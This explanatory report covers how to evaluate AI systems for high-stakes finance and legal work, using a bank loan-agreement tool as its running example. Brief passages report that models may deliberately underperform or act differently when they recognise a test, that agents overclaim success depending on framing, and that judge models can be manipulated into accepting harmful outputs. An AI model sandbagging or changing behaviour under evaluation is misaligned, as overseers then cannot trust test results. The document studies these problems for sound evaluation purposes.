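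A sound probability doesn't guarantee a sound decision either. With the costs above and no option to refer, the tool should report a breach whenever its probability exceeds 5,000 / (5,000 + 50,000), or about 9%. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on decisions of this kind. Each model first estimated a probability from the evidence alone, then saw the cost of each error and chose an action. Before special training, the models chose actions that contradicted their stated probabilities. They also changed those probabilities after seeing the costs, although the evidence was the same. Training helped substantially, but a bank is probably safer if ordinary software applies the cut-off.

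### Worst cases

Expected loss is an average, and a bank that can absorb a hundred losses of $20,000 may not survive one of $200 million. An evaluator should therefore also report the number of serious errors, the largest plausible loss and the results for the worst-performing topic or group.

Lonkar proves that no weighted average can replace this. Suppose reading the sign of an amount correctly counts for 10% of a score. A system that always gets the sign wrong but everything else right scores 90% and beats a system that scores 85% on everything.

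*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy scores miss in a legal task, using 2,000 questions about renting a home in New South Wales, Australia. The largest group, with 740 questions, concerns rent, bonds and charges. The researchers divided the questions into 1,400 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for the final test, keeping questions based on the same legal issue in the same set. They fixed the model, legal sources, prompts and marking procedure before looking at the test questions.

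All five set-ups used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and each added a safeguard to the one before:

- **Direct generation** answers from retrieved legal material without further checks.
- **Applicability-aware retrieval** checks that the material fits the jurisdiction, the type of tenancy and the topic.
- **Evidence-first generation** builds a cautious answer from selected evidence before the model words it.
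- **Evidence-checked generation** compares the important statements with the sources cited for them.
- **The full system** also chooses explicitly whether to answer, ask for a missing fact, abstain or refer the user elsewhere.

Two legal experts marked the test responses independently, with substantial agreement (kappa 0.78). They settled their differences before fixing the labels. A response counted as trustworthy only if it met every applicable criterion for legal correctness, evidence and the decision whether to answer. It also had to avoid seven kinds of "hard failure", such as a fabricated citation, an unsupported deadline or the law of the wrong jurisdiction.

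| Set-up | Accuracy | Hard failures | Trustworthy responses | Right decision whether to answer | Claims supported by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 82.3% | 20.7% | 58.7% | 68.3% | 70.2% |
| Applicability-aware | 83.0% | 15.7% | 65.7% | 68.7% | 77.8% |
| Evidence-first | 83.7% | 11.7% | 72.0% | 69.0% | 84.5% |
| Evidence-checked | 83.7% | 8.0% | 78.0% | 69.0% | 91.2% |
| Full | 84.0% | 5.7% | 82.3% | 88.7% | 92.0% |

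Accuracy was 1.7 points higher in the full set-up than in the simplest one, which was not a statistically significant difference, but hard failures fell from 62 responses to 17. At least 71 of the 300 responses from the simplest set-up had the right answer but were not trustworthy. The evidence-checked version was as accurate as the evidence-first version but had fewer hard failures and better-supported claims. Better evidence hardly improved decisions about whether to answer, which improved only when the system had an explicit step for making them.

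The topics the full system handled worst also depended on the measure. Questions about ending a tenancy and disputes had the lowest share of trustworthy responses (75.9%), but questions about access, privacy and protection had the highest rate of hard failures (9.1%, compared with 3.4% for questions about the condition and use of the property).

Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because the safeguards check for the same things that the trustworthiness measure rewards. The study also covers only one small model and one state's tenancy law, its questions are simpler than many renters' real problems, and it did not track what renters did with the answers. It still provides strong evidence that accuracy can miss large differences in serious failures, but deciding whether 17 hard failures in 300 are acceptable requires a different kind of judgment.

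### Four choices that can change the winner

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that no technical procedure can supply one on its own, because evaluators make four value choices along the way. They choose the metrics, decide how to balance them, decide how to measure them and set the results they will accept. Each choice can reverse the order of the bank's two systems:

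| Choice | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Which metrics | Accuracy: 95% against 88% | Expected loss: $1,000,000 against $233,000 |
| How to balance them | Equal weight on the share of questions answered and the share of those answers that are right: 97.5 against 93.9 | 80% of the weight on the share of answers that are right: 96.0 against 96.9 |
| How to measure them | Expected loss on 1,000 questions about simple agreements, where A gets 3 wrong and B gets 2 wrong but refers 110: $60,000 against $73,000 | Expected loss on the original mix of agreements |
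| Which results to accept | The tool must answer at least 90% of questions, and B answers 89% | No more than 2% of answers may be wrong, and A gets 5% wrong |

In cancer screening, evaluators often choose between recall, the share of real cancers that a system finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real. The F-score combines them, but its formula makes it hard for outsiders to see how much weight each received. Reporting the two separately is more transparent, but the evaluator then has to set a threshold for each, which still requires judging how much each one matters.

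A test set reveals errors only for the groups it represents well enough. Melanoma, for example, can look different in different populations. A developer may balance a test set by sex and by ethnicity separately and still include too few black women to notice that a diagnostic system fails them.

How well a system must perform depends on what it will replace. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would expect a system that takes over from dermatologists to outperform them, but one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to perform as well. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, suggests that systems should generally be at least as accurate as the average human at the task, or as a conventional technical system if a more accurate one is in common use. To go below this minimum, a provider would have to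 prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Schnurr considers requiring more than human accuracy to compensate for new risks such as opacity, but notes that benefits do not simply offset risks of such a different kind.

The bank could set its own minimum standard by having credit officers answer the same 1,000 questions. It should compare their results with the tool's for each type of error, because the tool could match their overall accuracy and still miss more breaches.

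### When the metric itself fails

A reasonable metric can still go wrong in use. Flanagan, Das and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs*, set out a method developed mainly at the US bank BNY. It lists 13 ways in which a metric can fail, in five categories: data, model, process and annotation, governance and compliance, and ethics and reputation. Each has a rating for probability and for impact, along with a mitigation. Four of them show how the bank could apply the method to its expected-loss figure:

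| Failure | Probability / impact | In the loan example | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs drift away from the data used to set the metric | High / high | The bank starts making larger loans, so errors cost more | Detect changes automatically and revalidate the metric |
| Experts score too generously to speed up approval | Medium / high | An officer marks a missed breach as minor | Use blinded review and rotate reviewers |
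| Experts have time to check only a few answers | High / medium | A sample of 50 answers contains no missed breach | Combine automated checks with periodic expert review |
| Staff who know why the metric was chosen leave | High / high | Nobody can explain the $20,000 | Record the reasons and hold regular handovers |

BNY's own experts produced the ratings, which reflect that bank's uses, and the paper does not test whether they predict actual failures. Another bank should treat them as a starting point and make its own ratings. None of the 13 entries directly covers a metric that gives errors the wrong weights from the start, although Flanagan and colleagues call for metrics that capture severity. The bank could add this as a fourteenth entry and test for it by changing the prices it assigns to errors until the preferred system changes, as in the $825 calculation.

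### Can an evaluator put a price on a right?

Putting a price on errors is reasonable enough when the losses are the bank's own, but it is harder to defend when a mistranslated date leads to someone being denied asylum, or wrong advice about a notice period leads to a tenant losing their home. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that using a single factor to weight errors presupposes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system, which is ethically controversial. Adding up costs also allows small savings for many people to outweigh a grave harm to one. The price may also leave out losses to the person harmed. For example, $20,000 may include the bank's loss from a wrong answer but not the wages that a wrongly accused borrower can no longer pay.

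An agency that declines to put a price on errors still makes a trade-off. Suppose it pays a human translator $50 to check a machine translation only when the system's confidence is below 95%. If the confidence is well calibrated and the translator never errs, this rule implies that the agency values avoiding a mistranslation at $50 / 0.05 = $1,000. Officials who find that figure far too low for an asylum case have a reason to raise the cut-off. But the calculation can't justify any particular price, so the objection still counts against relying on expected loss alone.

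One answer is to set hard limits on serious errors. Under Lonkar's scheme, a system passes only if its overall score is high enough and the rate of each critical error stays below its own maximum. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly proposes a veto when a system presents an unsafe, unsupported legal claim as settled. Such limits avoid putting a monetary value on rights, but somebody still has to justify where they are set. If the limit is zero, no finite test can prove that a system meets it, and a tool could meet it by referring every question to a human.

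Evaluators should also apply the limits to each affected group separately. Suppose 100 of the bank's 1,000 questions concern small family firms, and 8 of B's 10 errors are on those questions. B is wrong on 8% of the questions about these firms and about 0.2% of the rest. The overall error rate of 1% doesn't show this difference, and a small firm may be less able to survive a frozen credit line.

The builder of a system should not set its threshold, because the builder wants the system approved. Lonkar gives that task to the owner of the workflow, who must set the limits before testing and may not relax them after seeing the errors. In a bank this would probably be the head of credit, who is independent of the builder but does not bear the borrower's losses either. The choice of judge matters because people disagree about severity. Lei and colleagues compared severity rankings from 25 human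 annotators with those from language models and found a correlation of 0.71, which is clear but far from perfect agreement. For uses that affect rights, there is a good case for consulting the people affected, or their representatives, before anyone sets the limits.

Expected loss is still useful once the limits are set. Lonkar argues that a combined score may be used to rank the systems that pass but should not be used to decide which ones pass. The bank would first discard any version of the tool that exceeds a limit, overall or for one group of borrowers, and then choose the remaining version with the lowest expected loss. If no version remains, the bank's officers keep reading the agreements themselves.

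## How certain is a test result, and how long does it stay true?

A limit on serious errors helps only if the bank can tell whether a version of the loan tool stays below it. No test can show this directly, because the bank needs to know how the tool will handle thousands of later questions, and a test shows only how it handled a few hundred on particular days, with the model, the law and the market as they were then.

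### These questions, or questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, issued as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the test could have contained. A single percentage can mean either. The bank needs generalised accuracy, because its officers will ask about agreements that aren't in the test.

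The two have different margins of error. For example, versions C and D of the tool might each get 80 of 100 questions right. C gets the same 80 right every time, while D has an 80% chance of getting each question right, so it misses different questions from run to run. The standard error measures how far a result typically falls from the true value. When a share s of n independent answers is correct, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), or 4 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the result.

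| Standard error, in percentage points | C: same mistakes every run | D: mistakes move |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, one run | 0 | 4 |
| Benchmark accuracy, five runs | 0 | 1.8 |
| Generalised accuracy, one run | 4 | 4 |
| Generalised accuracy, five runs | 4 | 1.8 |

More runs make the estimate for D more precise, but for C the bank needs new questions. Most systems fall between the two. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a case in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

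A generalised linear mixed model estimates both kinds of variation together. A simple version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + q

Here p is the chance that the language model answers a question correctly, a is its general ability, and q is an adjustment for the question, positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. The method treats the values of q as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. With a = 2, the chance of a right answer is 88% on an average question, 98% when q is 2 and 50% when q is −2. The result of a single run still varies by chance, with variance p(1 − p). The evaluator runs each question several times and finds the ability and the spread of difficulty that best fit the results. Failing a question every time suggests that it is hard for the model, while passing it half the time suggests run-to-run variation.

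Keller and colleagues tried this on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed model's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging but had narrower confidence intervals. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, warns that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer who ignored this distinction could pay more for a model that happened to suit the benchmark's questions.

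The method also shows what kind of failures lie behind a score. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and spotting invalid logic. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task were more consistent when the same question was run again but varied more from one question to the next. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. A credit officer's sense of which agreements are hard may be an equally poor guide to where the tool will fail.

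The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution, and no formula can correct for a sample of unusually tidy agreements.

Adding more questions also cannot remove uncertainty that comes from other sources. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a larger mixed model to 29,923 results from 54 language models on nine benchmarks, with 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and take steps). The mixed model has separate terms for how well a language model suits a benchmark and how well it suits a scaffold on that benchmark. Either can change the ranking even when the language models' average abilities stay the same. The bank could therefore know a model's accuracy in one vendor's tool very precisely and still know little about its accuracy in another's.

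### When no serious error appears

Suppose the preferred version of the tool makes no serious error on 300 independent questions. If its true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, that chance is just under 5%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%. Any higher rate would produce at least one serious error in more than 95% of such tests. When a test finds no serious errors, the rule of three puts this bound at about 3 divided by the number of questions.

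If officers ask 10,000 questions a year, a rate of 1% means about 100 serious errors. At $50,000 each, the invented price of a missed breach, they would cost $5 million. The true number may well be zero, but a test of this size cannot rule out 100, even if it finds no serious errors.

| Rate the bank wants to stay below | Clean, independent tests needed | Serious errors a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
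| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1 |

A single serious error among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. After repairing the fault, the bank would need to test the tool on new questions. A clean result on the same 300 would no longer support the 1% bound, because the builder would have fitted the tool to those questions.

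The bank should also report how often the tool misses a real breach, separately from its error rate across all questions. If only 2% of the bank's questions concern a real breach, a random sample of 300 contains about six. A tool that catches all six could still miss up to 39% of breaches, since a tool with that miss rate would catch six in a row about 5% of the time. The bank should therefore collect past cases in which a borrower broke a term and test the tool on those.

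Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between an acceptable error rate and one twice as high. For rates of 0.5% and 1%, 138 clean tests halve the odds of the higher rate, and 458 cut them to a tenth. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, even 520 clean tests reduce the odds by only 23%, so a person who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 43%.

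Kaur studies harmful responses to hostile prompts, but the calculation works for any rare error. It also suggests that fewer tests are needed if a weak system would probably fail them and a sound one would probably pass. In Kaur's illustration, a procedure flags 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. One clean trial of that procedure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. The bank could write agreements in which a late amendment reverses the original clause. These would show whether the tool mishandles such amendments, but the bank would still need ordinary agreements to estimate how often that matters.

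### Ten questions about one agreement

All these figures assume independent questions, but the bank's questions are unlikely to be independent, because preparing 30 agreements and asking ten questions about each is cheaper than preparing 300 agreements. If the tool misreads the definition of "earnings" in one agreement, it may get several of the ten questions wrong, and if the agreement is well drafted, the tool may get all ten right. Ten answers about one agreement therefore contain less information than answers about ten different agreements.

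The design effect measures the loss. With m questions per agreement and a correlation of r between results on the same agreement, it is

1 + (m − 1)r

For ten questions and a correlation of 0.2, this gives 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 300 questions then provide about as much information as 300 / 2.8 = 107 independent ones, so the upper bound from the rule of three is about 2.8% instead of 1%. At 10,000 questions a year, a clean result would be compatible with about 280 serious errors a year.

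This is an approximation, because the formula assumes equal numbers of questions per agreement and was designed for averages rather than for samples with no errors. The bank also has to guess the correlation for serious errors, because it can't calculate one from a test that found none. It can try several values, from no correlation, where the 300 questions count in full, to perfect correlation, where they count as 30.

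Adjusting for related questions can make a benchmark's standard error much larger. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without this adjustment. The adjusted standard error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in different languages. On the reading test RACE-H, it was only 1.10 times as large. The ratio for DROP means that its 9,622 questions contain about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

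With the same 300 questions, the bank would do better to ask three about each of 100 agreements, which gives an effective sample of about 214. It should also check for larger groups of related agreements. Agreements from one law firm often share a template, so they are not independent tests.

### The same question again

If a tool has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each time and the runs are independent, eight officers who ask it the same question have only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of all getting the right answer. But if the tool always fails on the same 10% of questions and is always right on the rest, all eight officers will get the right answer to 90% of questions. An accuracy of 90% from a single run is consistent with either case.

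Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance on benchmark testing, explains that an organisation can find and work around a model's failures, for instance by sending those tasks to a person, only if the same tasks fail each time. The comment recommends running every task several times and reporting the variation on each.

The research behind the comment is about agents, which are systems where a language model uses software tools to take a series of actions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 τ-bench tasks because earlier research had found mistakes in them, such as wrong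 answer keys. Each model attempted every task five times.

Their measure of consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which a model succeeds on a given task. A model that always succeeds on a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Consistency was low for all 15 models. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and the accuracy of the models' stated confidence, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The study used only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and stronger models have appeared since. Its findings give a bank reason to test its own tool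 repeatedly, but they can't reliably predict what those tests will show.

Research in finance and law has found similar instability. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran five models 16 times per condition on financial tasks. With temperature, the randomness setting, at zero, two small models gave fully consistent output, while the largest was consistent in only 12.5% of runs. Database queries stayed stable even at a slightly higher temperature, but answers based on a document search drifted, which is a bad sign for a tool like the bank's. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked leading models of the time 500 hard questions from real cases. Even at temperature zero, the models sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again.

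### The same question in other words

An officer may ask "Has the borrower broken the debt limit?" or "Is the borrower within the debt limit?" The wording should not affect the finding. An invariance test checks this by changing something irrelevant and counting how many findings change.

Rabanser and colleagues gave each agent five rewordings of every task. Most models coped well with technical faults, such as a failed connection to another program, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* tested whether order affects how models decide legal disputes. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

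A system can pass a repeat test and fail an invariance test, so a bank that only repeats its questions could wrongly conclude that the system is stable. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), ten model configurations made 510 judgments about statements on 30 contracts. Two small models gave the same answers when the researchers repeated the request, but changed at least 10% of them when the same statements appeared in a different order.

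Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, includes an invariance test called AA-Symmetry in its Decision Index. The index mainly covers decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give each a probability. AA-Symmetry makes 440 variations of 120 questions by reordering the options, swapping their labels or negating yes/no questions. Artificial Analysis says that in the current version, a question scores 0 if the most probable option changes between variations. Otherwise, the more the probability of that option varies, the lower the score. For example, if a model gives the right one of two options a probability that ranges from 70% to 90%, the question scores 0.6 out of 1.

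In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Clef's answer stayed the same on 67% of questions, GLiDE v1.2's on 88%, Drex Max v1.1's on 91% and Mammoth 27B's on 99%. Mammoth 27B scored high largely because it kept answering that it did not know, so an invariance score means little without the share of questions answered.

When an answer does change, the cause can be hard to identify. Suppose the tool answers "yes" both when asked whether the borrower has broken the term and when asked whether it has complied. The tool may favour the word "yes", or whichever option comes first. Huang (2026) points out that flipping a yes/no question cannot separate these explanations, because the verdict, the answer word and its position all change together. Huang instead varies the direction of the question, the order of the options and their labels independently. With two settings for each, the bank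 would ask eight versions of the question and could see which change affected the answer.

Context can affect a result as much as wording can. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave agents simulated investment returns and asked whether they could build a forecast that would beat the historical average. The instructions included one added sentence describing earlier research as either encouraging or discouraging. On identical data, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a successful forecast in 61% of samples with the encouraging sentence and 32% with the discouraging one. An officer who writes "this borrower has always been reliable" may influence the loan tool in the same way, so the bank should include such remarks in its test.

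### How a result expires

A test result can stop being true without anyone at the bank doing anything.

**The model changes.** Some suppliers offer a model under an undated name and may replace the model without changing the name. Liu could access two OpenAI models only under such names, so Liu repeated the original tests before comparing them with later ones. The false-positive rates had moved little, from 16% to 20% for one model and from 44% to 41% for the other, but Liu had to rerun the tests to find that out. A new model may also report confidence differently, so that a cut-off of 98.5% no longer catches the same errors.

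**The prompt changes.** A vendor that improves a prompt in effect delivers a new system, because even one added sentence can change error rates. In another experiment, Liu added a sentence telling the agents to report success only if the evidence passed a standard statistical threshold. When the data contained nothing to find, Claude Opus 5.5's rate of false claims fell from 34% to 3%. But when there was a real pattern, the share of samples in which it found the pattern also fell, from 74% to 45%. The size of the effect differed greatly between models.

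**The law changes.** A court may decide that a common clause means something other than what lenders had assumed. The tool's old answers and the bank's answer key would then both be wrong, and rerunning the old test would mark those outdated answers as correct.

**The market changes.** The tool might miss 5% of real breaches. If 2% of 10,000 questions a year concern a breach, it misses 10. If interest rates rise and the share reaches 8%, it misses 40, although the tool and its miss rate are the same. Hard times may also bring new types of amendment that the test did not include.

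### Regression tests, monitoring and triggers

A regression test is a fixed set of questions that an organisation runs again after every change, to check that what worked before still works. The bank should compare the old and new versions question by question. If 12 answers go from wrong to right and another 12 from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same, but officers have lost 12 answers they could rely on. Miller also recommends comparing models on the same questions for a statistical reason. Two models tend to do badly on the same questions, so comparing them question by question gives a less noisy estimate of the difference between them. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of that estimate without adding questions.

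A regression set finds common faults well but can easily miss rare ones. If an update raised the rate of serious errors from zero to 0.2%, a test of 300 questions would still produce no serious errors 55% of the time. The bank should therefore add new questions after each important change.

Monitoring fills part of the gap by checking the tool's real work. Rabanser and colleagues call for repeated evaluation over time, because reliability can decline unnoticed as conditions become less like those of the test. The bank could have an experienced officer recheck 25 randomly chosen answers every week. The sample has to include "no breach" answers, since nobody is likely to complain about those. If the rate of serious errors rose to 2%, the officer would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one within six weeks. By then, the tool would have made about 23 serious errors at the bank's usual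 volume. A larger sample would shorten the delay, and how much delay is acceptable depends on the stakes.

Cheaper signals can give an earlier warning. A sudden fall in referrals, a rise in average confidence or a new type of document suggests that something has changed, though none of them measures how often the tool is wrong. The bank should decide in advance which events will trigger a new test:

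| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Repeat the full test and reset the confidence cut-off |
| Someone edits the prompt, document search or filters | Run the regression set and some fresh questions |
| A new law or judgment affects a clause | Have lawyers correct the answer key, then retest the clause |
| The bank enters a new market, or breaches become more common | Test a new sample of recent agreements |
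| A recheck finds a serious error | Return that type of agreement to officers until the cause is known |
| A set period passes without any of these | Repeat the test anyway, in case a change went unnoticed |

These triggers work only if someone has recorded which version the bank tested. They also depend on accurate grading, because a careless grader can miss a real decline or report a false one.

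### When a model may recognise a test

Every method so far assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. A model that recognised a test might also take more care than usual. If it behaves differently whenever it infers that it is being tested, asking more questions reveals little about how it behaves at work. Three thousand clean results would then bound the error rate only under test conditions, and the rate at work could be higher.

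This can matter even if the loan tool has no hidden aim. Test files often contain clues, such as a borrower called "Example Company", unusually tidy scans or questions in a uniform style, and a model may respond differently to these files simply because they resemble tests in its training data. The bank can reduce the clues by using real agreements and officers' own questions, and by mixing test cases into the ordinary queue, but it cannot prove that none remain.

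Rechecking real work avoids much of the difficulty, because the tool answers before anyone selects the case. But this evidence comes only from use, so the bank could begin with a trial period. During the trial, the tool would answer real questions, while officers would read every agreement themselves and reach their own answers before seeing the tool's.

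## Who or what should grade the answers?

During such a trial, the tool and the officers will sometimes disagree, and somebody has to decide who is right. Every error rate depends on those decisions. If the grader is lenient, the tool looks better than it is, and a larger test makes the error rate more precise without correcting this bias.

The bank can grade answers with an answer key, experts, a rubric, a judge model or a combination of these. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or program uses to grade an open-ended answer.

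| Grader | What it can grade in the loan example | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The finding: "breach", "no breach" or referral | Expert time once, then almost nothing | The key contains a mistake or leaves out a defensible answer |
| Expert | Anything, including the reasoning | Expert time for every answer | Experts disagree, or hurry |
| Rubric | The explanation, point by point | Expert time to write it, plus a grader to apply it | It omits something important, or the total misleads |
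| Judge model | The finding and the explanation | Often less than a cent per answer | It makes the same mistake every time |

In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, each expert charged about $1.50 per answer. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) paid about $460 for 110,571 calls to judge models, or about 0.4 cents each. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in cost explains why evaluators are tempted to have a model do the grading.

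### Why experts disagree

Two graders can agree often just by luck. Suppose two lawyers each pass 90% of the tool's answers. Even if they graded at random, they would both pass 81% of answers and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the lawyers agree on 86%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18, or only 0.22. If each had passed half the answers, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also handles more than two graders and scores on a scale.

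Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every answer gets the same label, so *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out and uses raw agreement and two other measures. On one of the paper's sets, 50 financial questions, the graders' first choices agreed 98% of the time. One of the two other measures, PABAK, is twice the raw agreement minus one, which gives the two lawyers 0.72 in both cases. The bank would do best to publish the full table of which lawyer passed what, so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

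Even experienced graders often disagree. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), financial analysts with about ten years' experience agreed on 81% of rubric items (kappa 0.62). In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored exam answers from 0 to 10, and their scores differed by almost two points on average.

How often graders agree depends largely on what they have to judge. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), graders disagreed about whether someone else could check and maintain a financial model built by an AI system, but rarely about the numbers. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) split legal answers into separate points, which raised lawyers' agreement on correctness by 11% but did little for agreement on relevance. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators agreed only 26% of the time (alpha 0.10) on whether a simplified text kept its legal meaning.

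*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) traces one disagreement to a gap in the grading rules. Three trained examiners for the Thai bar graded the same 15 answers using the same regulation and model answers. They largely agreed on ten of them (alpha 0.75), but alpha for all 15 was only 0.36. The other five answers concerned a company director's authority, and some candidates had reached the right conclusion without naming the section of the code that decides the case. The regulation gives 7 or 8 points for a right conclusion with good reasoning and at most 1 if the reasoning is unusable, but it has no rule for answers that omit the decisive section. Two examiners gave 6 to 8 points and the third gave 1 or 2.

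The researchers then gave the same answers to 26 judge models. On the disputed answers, 22 models scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the stricter reading. An evaluator who picks the judge model that agrees best with most experts will therefore tend to lose the minority view. This result comes from one question and one dissenting examiner, but a bank's lawyers could easily split the same way over an answer that correctly finds no breach but cites the wrong clause.

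### When no single answer is right

The bank has to deal with such disagreements before it calculates a score. If its grading rule doesn't cover the case, the bank can add to it, for instance by specifying that a right finding with the wrong clause fails. It cannot do this when the law itself is unsettled and two lawyers each have a sound reading of the same term. The bank could then write the answer key to accept either finding or to require a referral, and report the disputed questions separately.

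Disputed items also affect the choice of judge model. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the judge that looks best can depend on how evaluators collect and combine human ratings and how they measure agreement. If each of five lawyers must pick one label and only the majority label is recorded, a 3–2 split looks the same as 5–0. The bank could instead ask the lawyers to mark every label they would defend.

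### What a rubric adds

A rubric replaces one broad judgment with many small ones. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in finance and law, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion had to be either true or false of an answer, cover a single point and contain all the information a grader needs. For each criterion, the expert chose one of six levels of importance, then a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant tax provision.

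Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. When two experts used the criteria to grade answers, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59. Experts can endorse a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it, though the two figures are not directly comparable because only kappa corrects for chance agreement.

Like any weighted average, a rubric's total can hide a serious error, so the bank should count those separately.

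### How a judge model works

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, has a fairly typical set-up:

1. A program puts together a prompt with the task, a reference solution and the answer to grade, always in that order and without saying who or what wrote the answer.
2. The judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, scores the answer on ten aspects, including the result, the legal grounds and the application of the law to the facts.
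3. A program combines the scores into a total out of 100 and converts it to the German scale of 0 to 18 points.
4. The researchers compare some of the grades with those of human graders and of five other judge models, and run the judge three times to see whether its grades change.

Other judges compare two answers and pick the better one, or work without a reference solution. A judge's agreement with experts can depend heavily on its instructions. In *FrontierFinance*, the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts' rose from 0.20 to 0.63 when the judge received a rubric, although someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for the comparison.

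### Plausible grades and hidden biases

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) argues that researchers adopted judge models before testing them properly. Researchers generally assumed that judges can stand in for people, grade competently, handle large volumes and save money. Their main evidence was that judges' scores correlated with human ratings, but those ratings were often poorly defined. For example, three studies validated judges on the "fluency" ratings in SummEval, a collection of summaries. One study used the original definition of fluency, one wrote its own and one gave none.

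Language models used as judges gained acceptance largely on face validity, which means that their output looks plausible. They write fluent reasons for their grades. In the studies that Chehbouni and colleagues discuss, researchers checked whether those reasons were coherent or stable, but not whether they reflected how the model had arrived at the grade. Chehbouni and colleagues base their argument on a selection of often-cited papers rather than a systematic review, and later work has tested judges more thoroughly.

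*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models released up to April 2026. It measured position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears, by showing each pair of answers in both orders. Without bias, the first position should win half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased judge but also the most consistent when repeating a judgment, so an evaluator who checked only consistency would have chosen it.

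Earlier studies found that judges favour long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no such effect in any of the 21 judges, though they tried only one set of instructions. Self-preference may be harder to avoid. Chehbouni and colleagues cite studies in which judges favoured answers from models in their own family, and the effect was stronger when a model closely related to the judge had produced training data for the model under test. A bank should therefore not grade the loan tool with the model that runs inside it. Judges can also be manipulated. In one study of models that screen for harmful content, small changes to the text led a judge to accept up to 100% of harmful outputs.

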